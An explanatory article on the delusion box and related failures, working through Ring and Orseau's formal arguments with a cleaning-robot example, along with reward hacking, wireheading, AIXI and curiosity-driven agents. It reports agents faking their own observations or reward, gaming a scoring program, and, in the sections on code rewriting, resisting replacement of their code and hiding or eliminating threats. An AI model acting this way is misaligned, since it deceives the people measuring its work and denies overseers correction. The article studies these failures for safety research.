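# Learned world models that serve an agent's own objectives: the delusion box and related failures

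## What are a reward, a true objective and a world model, and how can they come apart?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. It has no other access to the world, so any estimate of how well it is doing depends on its observations and on what it has learned about how the world works, either of which can be wrong. Some of these errors make things look better, by the agent's own measure, than they are. Such errors can occur without any special device, but the classic example involves one. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

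### The loop of action, observation and reward

Suppose a cleaning robot drives around an office, brushes the floor and photographs it every few seconds. A scoring program checks each photograph. The robot receives one point if the program finds no dirt, and nothing otherwise. The designers have trained the robot to collect as many points as it can.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the general pattern as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess program might get +1 or −1 at the end of a game and 0 at every earlier step. Ring and Orseau count the reward as part of the observation because it also reaches the agent from outside, and this convention is important. The history is the full record of actions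 and observations so far. The environment also has a state, which the agent in general does not see. For the robot, the state includes where the dirt actually is.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements several idealised agents in software, defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the history. The robot's policy can therefore depend on anything its camera has recorded, but not on a stain the camera has missed.

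The designers' true objective is a clean floor, and the points are a stand-in for it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes intended rewards, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent actually receives. Much of the standard theory of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward) assumes that the two agree and that the agent cannot interfere with how reward is computed. According to the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the computation of reward is always considered external to the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. That is a safe assumption in a simulated board game, but not for the cleaning robot, whose camera is mounted on its chassis within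 reach of its arm.

Somebody has to check the floor by other means to find out how well the robot does its job. Suppose an inspector wipes a white cloth across the floor each night and never shows the robot the result. The inspector's score measures true performance, which is how well the agent's behaviour meets the true objective, judged by a measure the agent does not receive and cannot alter.

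A utility function is a more general way than reward to give an agent a goal. It assigns a value to a history of actions and observations, or to a state of the world. In Ring and Orseau's formulation, it takes any history and returns a number between 0 and 1, and a reward-maximising agent is the special case in which that number is the latest reward. A cleaning robot's utility function might instead return 1 at the moment the robot's camera first shows every room free of dirt, and 0 at all other times, without any external reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the best-known theoretical agent from rewards to these more general utility functions, partly for safety reasons. An agent that maximises an external reward signal would arguably seek power to get more reward, whatever rewards its creators chose to give, and a utility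 function that users can specify might avoid this.

The world model is the agent's learned account of how the world works and what its actions will lead to. The robot's world model includes a map of the office, an estimate of how many brush passes a coffee stain needs, and a prediction of what the camera will show from each spot. The robot can use this model to compare plans before carrying any of them out. It then picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the accuracy of the model.

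### Universal agents

Much of the theory concerns universal agents, which nobody can build. A universal agent considers every environment a computer program could simulate, assigns each a probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

AIXI begins with a prior, a set of probabilities it holds before it has seen anything. Each candidate environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves it, and simple explanations start with much more weight than complicated ones. As the history grows, AIXI drops every program whose output disagrees with what it has observed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining weighted mixture as the agent's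 world model. The model's hypotheses cover both the reward and the surroundings, because AIXI starts out knowing neither.

For a toy version of the calculation, suppose only two programs still fit the agent's observations, a 10-bit program in which scrubbing removes the mark under the radiator and a 12-bit program in which the mark is permanent. Their weights are 2<sup>−10</sup> and 2<sup>−12</sup>, a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If scrubbing brings ten clean photographs when the mark comes off and none when it doesn't, its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If driving on brings six photographs either way, the agent scrubs. If the mark is still there afterwards, the agent rules out the shorter program, which predicted otherwise, and treats the mark as permanent. AIXI does this calculation for all programs at once. For each possible action, it considers every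 observation that could follow, the best response to each, and so on to the end of its planning period.

No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, since no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually output. Approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But theorists value the ideal mainly for what it rules out. Ring and Orseau point out that only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes it useful for discussing the limits of computable ones. If an agent with perfect inference and planning still covers its camera, then nobody can attribute the behaviour to a lack of intelligence or expect a more intelligent agent to avoid it.

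Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. It does not earn the most in every one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard, then gives an example of a "dogmatic" prior, under which an agent starts out strongly believing that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Such an agent may never test the belief. AIXI also has no hypothesis that contains AIXI itself, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Genewein and colleagues concede that a significant gap remains between this theory and how engineers build AI systems today.

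### Three ways for the robot to fail

Suppose the robot takes 100 photographs in a shift, and that honest work earns it about 70 points.

One evening the robot sticks a piece of tape over its lens. The scoring program finds no dirt in the black photographs and awards a point for each one, so the robot collects 100 points while the floor is no cleaner. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives nearly the same example, in which a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes disables its vision so that it won't find any. The fault here is falsified input. The robot's world model is accurate, since it correctly predicted 100 points for a covered lens. A better model would make this failure more likely, because a robot that can predict how its camera behaves is more likely to discover the tape.

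On another evening, the robot plans a route through a partition that builders put up last week and that is missing from its learned map. It compares a few hundred routes, and this one comes out best because it seems to avoid a long detour that every real route has to make. The robot expects 90 points, but it spends half the shift pushing against the partition and receives 40. This is model exploitation, the choice of behaviour that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it. The camera works, the points are awarded correctly, and the robot's low score soon reveals the mistake. Amodei and colleagues separate such cases from bad objectives. The systems they describe would behave correctly if their beliefs were perfect, but go wrong because their training data were poor or their models too limited. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*,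 gives the example of someone who, without any tampering with their inputs, mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may die trying to dry their hair.

The third evening is harder to classify. The robot has nearly finished a room when its camera shows a dark patch beside a filing cabinet. If the patch is dirt, the robot has to go back and scrub, but if it is a shadow, the robot can move on to the next room. The lamp is on the wrong side for a shadow, and the patch was there at noon as well. The robot classifies the patch as a shadow and leaves. The photograph is genuine, and the robot has no false map. It had the evidence to get the answer right, but interpreted that evidence in the way that let it finish. In people, psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in the way that supports a conclusion or action already favoured.

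One misclassified patch is little evidence of bias. Cameras are imperfect, so an unbiased robot will sometimes mistake dirt for shadow, and sometimes mistake shadow for dirt and scrub a clean floor. A robot biased toward seeing shadow makes the first mistake far more often than the second. A better test is to change the reward. If the designers start rewarding the robot for scrubbing, and it now classifies similar patches as dirt, then the reward has been driving the classification.

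These are three different faults, and researchers have largely studied them separately. In the first, the observations are false. In the second, the observations are true, but the model built from them has a gap, which the search for a good plan then finds. In the third, the agent's preference for an outcome affects how it interprets its observations.

AIXI is a good guide to the first fault but a poor one to the others. It updates its beliefs only by how well each program's predictions fit the history, regardless of the utility of outcomes, so convenience cannot lead it to mistake a patch for a shadow. It can at first favour programs that leave out a partition, but hitting the partition rules them all out. This correction works because AIXI's hypotheses include the true environment, which Aslanides calls the only strong assumption in the set-up. Real learners cannot rely on that assumption,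 because their models come from limited data and have a limited form, and may be unable to represent the true environment.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while doing badly on the true objective. Amodei and colleagues describe it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective the designer wrote down but perverts its intent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a formal definition. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes, and so makes messes to clean. The office robot could do even less work by parking in one spotless corner and photographing the same square metre 100 times.

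Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with the process that produces or delivers its reward. The robot in the corner doesn't do this. Its camera, pictures and scoring program all work as the designers intended, and their mistake was in what they chose to reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two types of tampering. An agent can change the reward function itself, for instance by editing the scoring program's code, or it can corrupt the information that function receives, as the robot with the tape does. Neither requires special access. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of ordinary moves. A capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.

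Reward tampering is also called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats. The rats could press a bar to stimulate their own reward centres directly, and they pressed it so much that they neglected food and sleep.

Whether a reward hack involves tampering affects what a designer can do about it. If the robot earns one point for each square metre it photographs for the first time that day, it can't keep earning points by parking in the corner. But a robot with tape over its lens can still get full marks under this rule by driving through every room in the building.

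## What is the delusion box, and why would a reward-maximising agent use it?

The tape over the cleaning robot's lens is a crude delusion box. Ring and Orseau studied a far more flexible one, which can turn any observation into any other, and asked which agents would use it. They argued that a reward-maximising agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists, and that an agent with a built-in goal and no reward signal will do the same.

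Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already raised the worry about reward in a 2004 mailing-list message titled *Re: Structure of AI*, which made two complaints about AIXI. The first was that its reward arrives through its input channel, which Yudkowsky considered a broken design for any AI meant to be friendly to people. The second was that the theory separates the agent from the world except through its inputs and outputs, so AIXI can't work out how hitting itself over the head with a hammer would affect its thinking. Yudkowsky predicted that a real AIXI would kill either itself or its user, but gave no derivation in the message. Ring and Orseau's two 2011 papers treat both subjects formally. The delusion-box paper deals mainly with control over inputs, and its companion, Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality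 in Artificial Agents*, deals with agents that can change their own code.

### How the agent values an action

The agent in both papers is a universal agent patterned on AIXI. At each step it chooses the action a with the highest value v<sub>t</sub>(ha), which it works out from two equations:

v<sub>t</sub>(ha) = Σ<sub>o</sub> ρ(o | ha) · v<sub>t</sub>(hao)

v<sub>t</sub>(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max<sub>a</sub> v<sub>t</sub>(ha)

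Here h is a history and |h| is its length in steps. The string ha is h followed by action a, and hao is ha followed by observation o. The subscript t is the step at which the agent decides.

The top equation gives the value of an action. The agent considers every observation o that could follow, multiplies the value of the resulting history by the probability of that observation, and adds up the results. The probability ρ(o | ha) comes from the agent's weighted list of programs. It is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output would be o.

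The bottom equation gives the value of a history as its weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The utility function u(h) scores the history so far, and the horizon function w(t, |h|) sets how much weight the agent, deciding at step t, gives to utility that arrives at step |h|. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation runs forward through all possible futures until the horizon weights reach zero.

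Suppose the cleaning robot has one more step to plan for. Scrubbing has an 80% chance of earning a point and driving on has a 60% chance, so scrubbing is the best action and is worth 0.8 points. If the latest photograph earned a point, the value of the history is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The robot can then use that figure to value the action one step earlier that would lead to this history.

For the reward-maximising agent, u(h) is the latest reward. The horizon weight is 1 for every step up to a fixed number m ahead and 0 after that, so the agent adds up its expected rewards over roughly the next m steps.

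These equations do not include the state of the world. Dirt on the floor can affect the robot's choice only through the photographs and points the robot expects the dirt to produce.

### The box and its program

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts, an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is an ordinary one that takes an action and returns an observation, o<sup>e</sup>. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent and applies a function d to each observation, so the agent receives o = d(o<sup>e</sup>).

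The agent chooses d as part of each action, which is a pair ⟨d<sub>t</sub>, a<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>⟩, where d<sub>t</sub> is the program the box runs at that step and a<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub> is the action sent to the inner environment. The box initially runs the identity function, which passes every observation through unchanged, so an agent that never changes the program receives the same observations as it would without the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the box's program, both for simplicity and to reflect how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

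Tape over a lens amounts to one fixed choice of d, which turns every picture black. A programmable box allows finer changes. If the inner environment returns a picture of a dirty floor and a reward of 0, the agent can have the box keep the picture and change the reward to 1.

Ring and Orseau intend the box to represent any short circuit of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. They think an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find one, since such an agent can usually alter much of its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors.

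The agent has to discover that its actions have two parts. P(DB) is the probability it currently assigns to there being a delusion box, and this probability can rise quickly. Suppose P(DB) starts at 1%. The agent happens to send out a program that sets the reward to exactly 0.372, and then receives a reward of 0.372. This result would be certain with a box, but would have a one-in-a-thousand chance without one if rewards take a thousand equally likely values. P(DB) therefore jumps to about 91%, and a second success with a different number takes it above 99.9%.

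The agent first has to try such a thing. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their argument needs. This assumption can fail, because an agent with a dogmatic prior that meddling with its sensors brings disaster could keep doing its task as intended and never find the box.

### Statement 1: the reward-maximiser uses the box

Ring and Orseau's first numbered statement is that the reward-maximising agent will use the delusion box to maximise its utility. They support it by comparing a pessimistic estimate of the value of using the box with an optimistic estimate of the value of not using it. Here, P stands for P(DB), r is the average reward per step that the agent expects without using the box, and all values are per step.

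Take an agent that tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent sets its reward to 1 at every step. If there is no box, the attempt does nothing useful, and the agent's reward could be as low as 0. The value of using the box is therefore at least

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P.

Now take an agent that leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it earns r by honest work. If there is no box, its reward could be as high as 1. The value of not using the box is therefore at most

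P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent is sure to prefer the box once the lower figure for using it exceeds the upper figure for not using it:

P > 1 − P(1 − r)

P + P(1 − r) > 1

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r).

The office robot earned about 70 points from 100 photographs, so r is 0.7 and the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 77%. At 80% confidence, using the box is worth at least 80 points a shift, while honest work is worth at most 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76 points.

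This bound does not depend on the length of the agent's plan. The companion paper writes out the sums over future steps for a related choice and derives the same expression. The number of steps multiplies both sides, so it cancels.

Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. It would probably use it much sooner, because the comparison strongly favours honest behaviour. In the calculation, an honest agent with r = 0.1 earns a tenth of the maximum if a box exists but the full maximum if none does, although the box has no effect on what honest behaviour earns. An agent that tries to use the box and fails also earns nothing for the rest of the plan.

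If honest work instead earns r in either case, the agent should use the box whenever P exceeds r. But a sensible agent could try the box for one step and go back to work if nothing happened. Over a plan of 100 steps, this trial risks only one step's reward for the chance of a perfect score, and it is worthwhile when P > r/(100 − 99r).

| Expected reward without the box (r) | Bound in Statement 1 | If honest work earns r with or without a box | If the agent can also give up after one failed step in 100 |
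|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

An agent that earns half the maximum by honest work thus has reason to test for a box when it thinks there is a 1% chance of finding one. (The last two columns are simple extensions of Ring and Orseau's calculation and are not in their paper.)

A higher reward r raises the threshold in the table, but the threshold stays below 1 for any r below 1. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which proposes a remedy for the problem, points out that exploration can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as the agent needs. A higher reward therefore only delays the agent's switch to the box. The paper adds that nothing in the argument is specific to AIXI, which Ring and Orseau treat as one case of a reward-maximiser.

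It also describes their arguments as incomplete proofs written in formal notation. Ring and Orseau are open about this, and call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their derivation compares using the box with never using it, but the value equations also allow the agent to work honestly now and use the box later. This gap is easy to close when the agent is certain that the box exists, because each step of waiting gives up 1 − r and gains nothing. The assumption about exploration is harder to remove, because Statement 1 covers only what an agent will do with a box it has found, not whether a given agent will find it.

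### Statement 2: removing the reward signal does not help

A designer might respond by removing the reward signal, as in Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. This agent's utility function is part of the agent. According to the companion paper, the function can be arbitrarily complex and needs no special signal from the environment. It returns 1 at the step when the agent achieves its goal and 0 at every other step, and the agent can achieve the goal only once. The horizon weight halves with each step of delay, so achieving the goal sooner is worth more to the agent.

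The weakness is that the utility function still measures success from observations. Suppose the robot's goal is for its camera to show each of three rooms free of dirt. The shortest string of observations that satisfies the utility function is then three photographs in a row, each showing a different clean room. Cleaning and photographing the rooms takes, say, 10 steps.

The honest route is worth 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.001, whether or not a box exists. With the box, the robot could program three clean photographs immediately, which would be worth 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 0.125. Counting a failed attempt as worthless, the value of using the box is at least 0.125 × P. The robot therefore uses the box at the latest when

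P > 2<sup>−10</sup>/2<sup>−3</sup> = 2<sup>−7</sup> = 1/128,

or a little under 1%. In general, if the shortest satisfying string has length s and the honest route takes l steps, the threshold is 2<sup>s − l</sup>. The honest route can't be the shorter of the two, because it has to end in satisfying observations as well. If they are equally long, the threshold is 1 and this argument gives the agent no reason to cheat. If the box saves one step, the threshold is a half, and if it saves thirty, it is about one in a billion.

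So the harder the honest task, the less confident the goal-seeker has to be before it tries the box. Low honest earnings also lower the reward-maximiser's threshold, but in Statement 1 it never falls below a half. The goal-seeker's threshold is so low largely because the agent is impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold in the three-room example would be 0.99<sup>7</sup>, or about 93%. But if this more patient robot could go back to cleaning after three wasted steps, the box would be worth trying once the robot was about 29% confident that it would work.

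Statements 1 and 2 rest on the same fact. Each utility function takes received observations as its input, and the box controls those. (Ring and Orseau extend the argument to an agent that seeks correct predictions, but expect an agent that seeks knowledge to avoid constant use of the box.)

### Is the agent deceived?

The word "delusion" suggests a false belief. Whether the agent in the box has one depends on what it needs to falsify.

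The reward-maximiser needs to falsify only its reward, so it still sees the dirty floor. It also has a complete record of its actions, including every program it sent to the box, so it can tell that it caused the stream of 1s, which it had correctly predicted. It therefore has all the information it needs to conclude that the floor is not clean.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a human drug user but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason and its supply of information about the world. More information, such as another photograph of the dirt, would not cure the robot, because it already knows the dirt is there and this fact has no bearing on its utility.

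The goal-seeker is in a worse position because its goal concerns the photographs. It has to replace the pictures of the three rooms with pictures of clean ones, and while it does, it can't see the rooms. Ring and Orseau say that such an agent blinds itself to the real world, and they consider this agent the closer parallel to human behaviour.

The box blinds the goal-seeker but gives it no reason to change its estimate of how dirty the rooms are. The agent's history contains the program that produced the clean pictures, so any hypothesis that includes the box explains them without supposing that the rooms are clean. In the three-room example, the blindness need last only three steps. After that, the agent has achieved its one goal and has no more utility to gain, so all its actions are equally good. Ring and Orseau break ties alphabetically, so the robot would then take whichever action came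 first, with the rooms still as dirty as before.

The universal agents in Ring and Orseau's model never forget an action, but a real system has limited storage and might keep the photographs of clean rooms after losing the record of how it made them. If it then learned from those photographs, it could come to believe that the rooms were clean. This would be a delusion in the ordinary sense, which the model doesn't cover.

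Ring and Orseau sometimes use the language of self-deception, as when they say that the knowledge-seeking agent will not deceive itself. That language fits if the agent's purpose is the one its designers had in mind, because the agent then accepts fake success. But the reward-maximiser gets exactly what it was after, judged by its actual utility function, and Ring and Orseau remark that from its own perspective the agent is just doing its job. The designers made the mistake, because they wanted clean rooms but wrote a utility function that depended on photographs and points.

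### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Most people stay away from hard drugs because of what the drugs would do to them later. An agent might avoid the delusion box for a similar reason if using it could lead to harm. But Ring and Orseau acknowledge that the agents described so far are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box.

The second half of their paper removes this protection, using a framework from the companion paper. The framework splits the agent into its code, a text that exists in the world like any other object, and a fictional oracle that can run any code instantly. In the companion paper, the agent can rewrite its code and the environment can read it. The delusion-box paper also lets the environment write to the code, so the agent can now plan for the kind of damage that Yudkowsky's hammer would do.

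An action now consists of a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for the agent's next code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run next. The value equations change because the agent can no longer assume that it will choose its own future actions. It instead works out what the next code would do and scores the results by its present utility function.

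The companion paper describes a similar choice, called the Simpleton Gambit. A scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that would make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance that it goes wrong. A reward-maximiser values its intelligence only as a means to reward, and Orseau and Ring argue that it accepts once it gives the promised outcome a probability above 1/(2 − r), the same threshold as for the box.

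A survival agent, by contrast, has a utility of 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. It can't accept the gambit, because any change to its code would reduce its utility to 0.

#### Statement 5: the survival agent may stop exploring

Ring and Orseau argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, even though it plans better the more it knows about possible dangers. They imagine an environment in which action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent finds this environment probable enough, it never tries action 0 again. Action 1 already brings the maximum utility, so the agent expects that trying action 0 would only reduce its utility.

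The agent may be wrong about this. The real environment might punish action 0 up to the last time the agent tries it and reward that action from then on, and the agent would never find out. Ring and Orseau describe such an agent as falling into a simple class of behaviour that it never escapes and that may keep it from information it needs to survive.

#### Statement 6: the reward-maximiser behaves like a survival agent

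The survival agent has no obvious use for the delusion box, since faked observations tell it nothing about threats to its code. Yet Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximiser with access to the box will act just as the survival agent does. They make the argument for a special case with these conditions:

- The agent's code can be only one of two things, the original or a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action and always makes the box output 0.
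- Everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, fits into the information part of the observation. The agent can therefore fake its reward and still see all that is going on.
- The agent is the optimal one, which already knows how its environment works and has nothing to learn.

While the original code is running, the agent keeps the box set to a reward of 1. If the environment installs the simpleton, the reward falls to 0 and stays there. So the agent receives 1 exactly as long as its original code survives, which is also how the survival agent's utility function works. Because the two agents also have the same horizon, they value every course of action in the inner environment identically. With the box supplying its maximum reward, the reward-maximiser only has to keep its code intact.

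The result depends a lot on what replaces the agent. Suppose a technician can reinstall the office robot's software so that it cleans honestly. As the robot with the box measures it, it would lose 30 points in every 100 photographs, because honest work earns only 70. It therefore has a reason to resist, though a weaker one than in the special case. If the replacement is an otherwise mindless program that holds the reward at 1, the robot loses nothing and has no reason to resist, while a survival agent would object just as strongly as before. This is essentially the Simpleton Gambit. The two agents can behave differently because the reward-maximiser protects its code only when its reward depends on that code.

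The scale of the rewards also affects whether the agent has a reason to protect its code. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, rewards run from 0 to 1, and an agent that loses its code receives 0. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and an agent without its code still counted as receiving 0, deletion would be as good as the highest reward, and the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

Ring and Orseau nevertheless interpret Statement 6 more generally. They expect that real-world reward-maximisers with access to a box can, under reasonable circumstances, behave precisely like survival agents, and that an agent that must learn about its environment will come to behave like the optimal one. They don't prove the second claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Statement 5. A learning agent that stops exploring too early may never discover what the optimal agent knows, including which actions put its code at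 risk.

The goal-seeker has a harder time in a dangerous world, because using the box replaces the observations it may need to watch for threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might pursue its goal without the box, unless doing so is itself dangerous. They suggest it might instead first look for a state in which it can safely go without real observations for as long as the box requires, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment.

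## Would an agent that seeks predictions or knowledge stay out of the box?

The reward-maximiser and the goal-seeker use the delusion box because it can produce whatever observations give them high utility. Ring and Orseau also considered two agents whose only aim is to understand the world. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its observations, and the knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn from them. Ring and Orseau argue that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box, but that the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to.

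### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise. It predicts the observation with the most weight across its list of programs. Like the reward-maximiser, it plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

Every error removes at least half the weight of the remaining programs, because the observation the agent predicted had at least as much weight as the one it received. If the true environment is a program of ℓ bits, the agent can make only about ℓ errors before it finds that program or one that predicts equally well. If a full description of the cleaning robot's office, including its people and dirt, takes a million bits, the robot could make up to about a million errors while it learns to predict what its camera will show.

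The robot can discover that it has a delusion box much sooner than it can identify the one true program, because many programs contain a box and their combined weight is greater than the true program's. Ring and Orseau argue that if the combined weight is 2<sup>−20</sup>, the robot needs only about 20 errors to become confident that it has a box. It then programs the box to show, say, a black picture at every step, and predicts that picture every time (Statement 3).

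The box lets the robot avoid the prediction errors it would otherwise still make. If it already knew the office well enough to predict every photograph, it would gain nothing from the box.

The box hides the world from the predictor, as it does from the goal-seeker, which matters once the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only alternative code is a simpleton that lets every observation through unchanged. Being rewritten this way would give the predictor a long run of errors, so it protects its original code much as a survival agent would. But it has to observe the world to notice threats, and that also leads to errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may still find the box appealing.

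### The dark-room objection

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem in theories of the brain. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things perceive and act to keep surprise low, where surprise is the improbability of what they sense. Critics object that an animal could do this best by staying in a dark, unchanging room, whereas real animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate over this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

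Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection depends on confusing two quantities. H(s) is the average unpredictability of sensations taken by themselves, which is indeed low in a dark room. H(s | m) is the average surprise given the animal's model m, which includes expectations that evolution has built into its body. The 2013 paper *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration as an example of what such a model can contain. An animal that expects a rich, changing world finds a dark room surprising and leaves. Friston says that animals that live in caves have evolved to expect them.

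Christopher Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this reply can fit any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image, and another does nothing. A third wanders off and finds a tartan flag to look at. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. Andy Clark, the philosopher, accepts the reply about dark rooms but doubts that the principle can explain every important feature of a mind.

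Friston's reply doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, because that agent drops its expectations when they fail. After a few errors it expects darkness, and from then on the dark room gives it maximum utility at every step. An animal can't get used to dehydration in the same way, because it would die. The reply therefore requires expectations that persist against the evidence, at least for a lifetime, and such expectations work much like goals. If designers gave the robot a fixed expectation of seeing clean floors, it would resemble the goal-seeking agent, which programs the box to show them.

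*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) offers another reply, that an agent minimising its long-term prediction error has reason to explore. This makes sense for an agent that will have to deal with the world eventually, because learning now prevents errors later. But the delusion box removes those later errors without any learning.

Experiments with trained agents also suggest that the environment matters. *SMiRL* (2019) rewards an agent for experiencing familiar states. In unstable environments, such an agent has to learn useful skills to keep its surroundings predictable, while a novelty-seeker can just watch things change. But in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues point out that a surprise-minimiser need not learn anything in a quiet environment. The same applies to a surprise-minimiser with a delusion box, since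 it can make any environment quiet.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history h. Its utility rises as its observations rule programs out. The horizon weight is 1 for the step m steps ahead and 0 for every other step, so only the agent's knowledge at that step counts.

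In the earlier example of the mark under the radiator, the program in which scrubbing works has a weight of 4/4096 and the one in which the mark is permanent has a weight of 1/4096, so ρ(h) is 5/4096. If the robot drives on, both programs remain and the total weight stays at 5/4096. If it scrubs, there is an 80% chance that only the first program remains and a 20% chance that only the second does, so the expected remaining weight is (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1)/4096, or 3.4/4096. The robot scrubs because it will then find out whether the mark comes off.

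Suppose the robot knows it has a delusion box and sets it to show a flooded office. Every remaining program that includes the box predicts this picture, so seeing it rules none of them out. Fake pictures can't push ρ(h) below the combined weight of the environments that contain a box. Real photographs can push it much lower, toward the weight of the one true environment, but using the box would block them. Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not consistently use the box. They expect, but do not prove, that the learning version will behave similarly.

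The word "consistently" matters because the robot's first experiments with the box do teach it something, by ruling out programs that have no box. A knowledge-seeker would therefore probably test the box and then lose interest. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau gives the intuition that an agent can't put new knowledge into its own observations, because it already knows what it would put there. He suspects that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

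In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeker can't be reduced to a survival agent. To simplify the argument, they use a related agent that has a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent that loses its code receives a predictable 0 from then on, so the agent needs its code intact to be surprised, but it must also find something it can't predict. A reward-maximiser with the box, by contrast, gets its maximum utility just by surviving.

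The knowledge-seeker still has a reason to protect its code and avoid being switched off, because it needs the code to keep learning. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the agent more timid.

### The noisy television

In the interview, Orseau acknowledges that the 2011 agent has a serious flaw. It works only in deterministic worlds and might stare at a detuned television forever, which Orseau says one could well consider self-delusion.

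The flaw comes from the agent's list of programs. Each program is deterministic, so none can represent static as random. Instead, for every possible sequence of static, the list contains programs with that sequence written into them, and each new frame eliminates most of the programs that remain. The agent's utility keeps rising as though it were learning, although the frames give it no information about what comes next.

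Researchers have found the same problem in trained agents. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for their own prediction errors, a method called curiosity, and gave most of them no other reward. In one version, the curious agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games tested. They also tended to avoid dying, although the researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. Death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict, so like the knowledge-seeker they had to stay alive to find anything new.

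Burda and colleagues then built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, the curious agents learned much more slowly, though some still succeeded after long training. The television is close to a delusion box because the agent can use it to produce rewarding observations without making progress.

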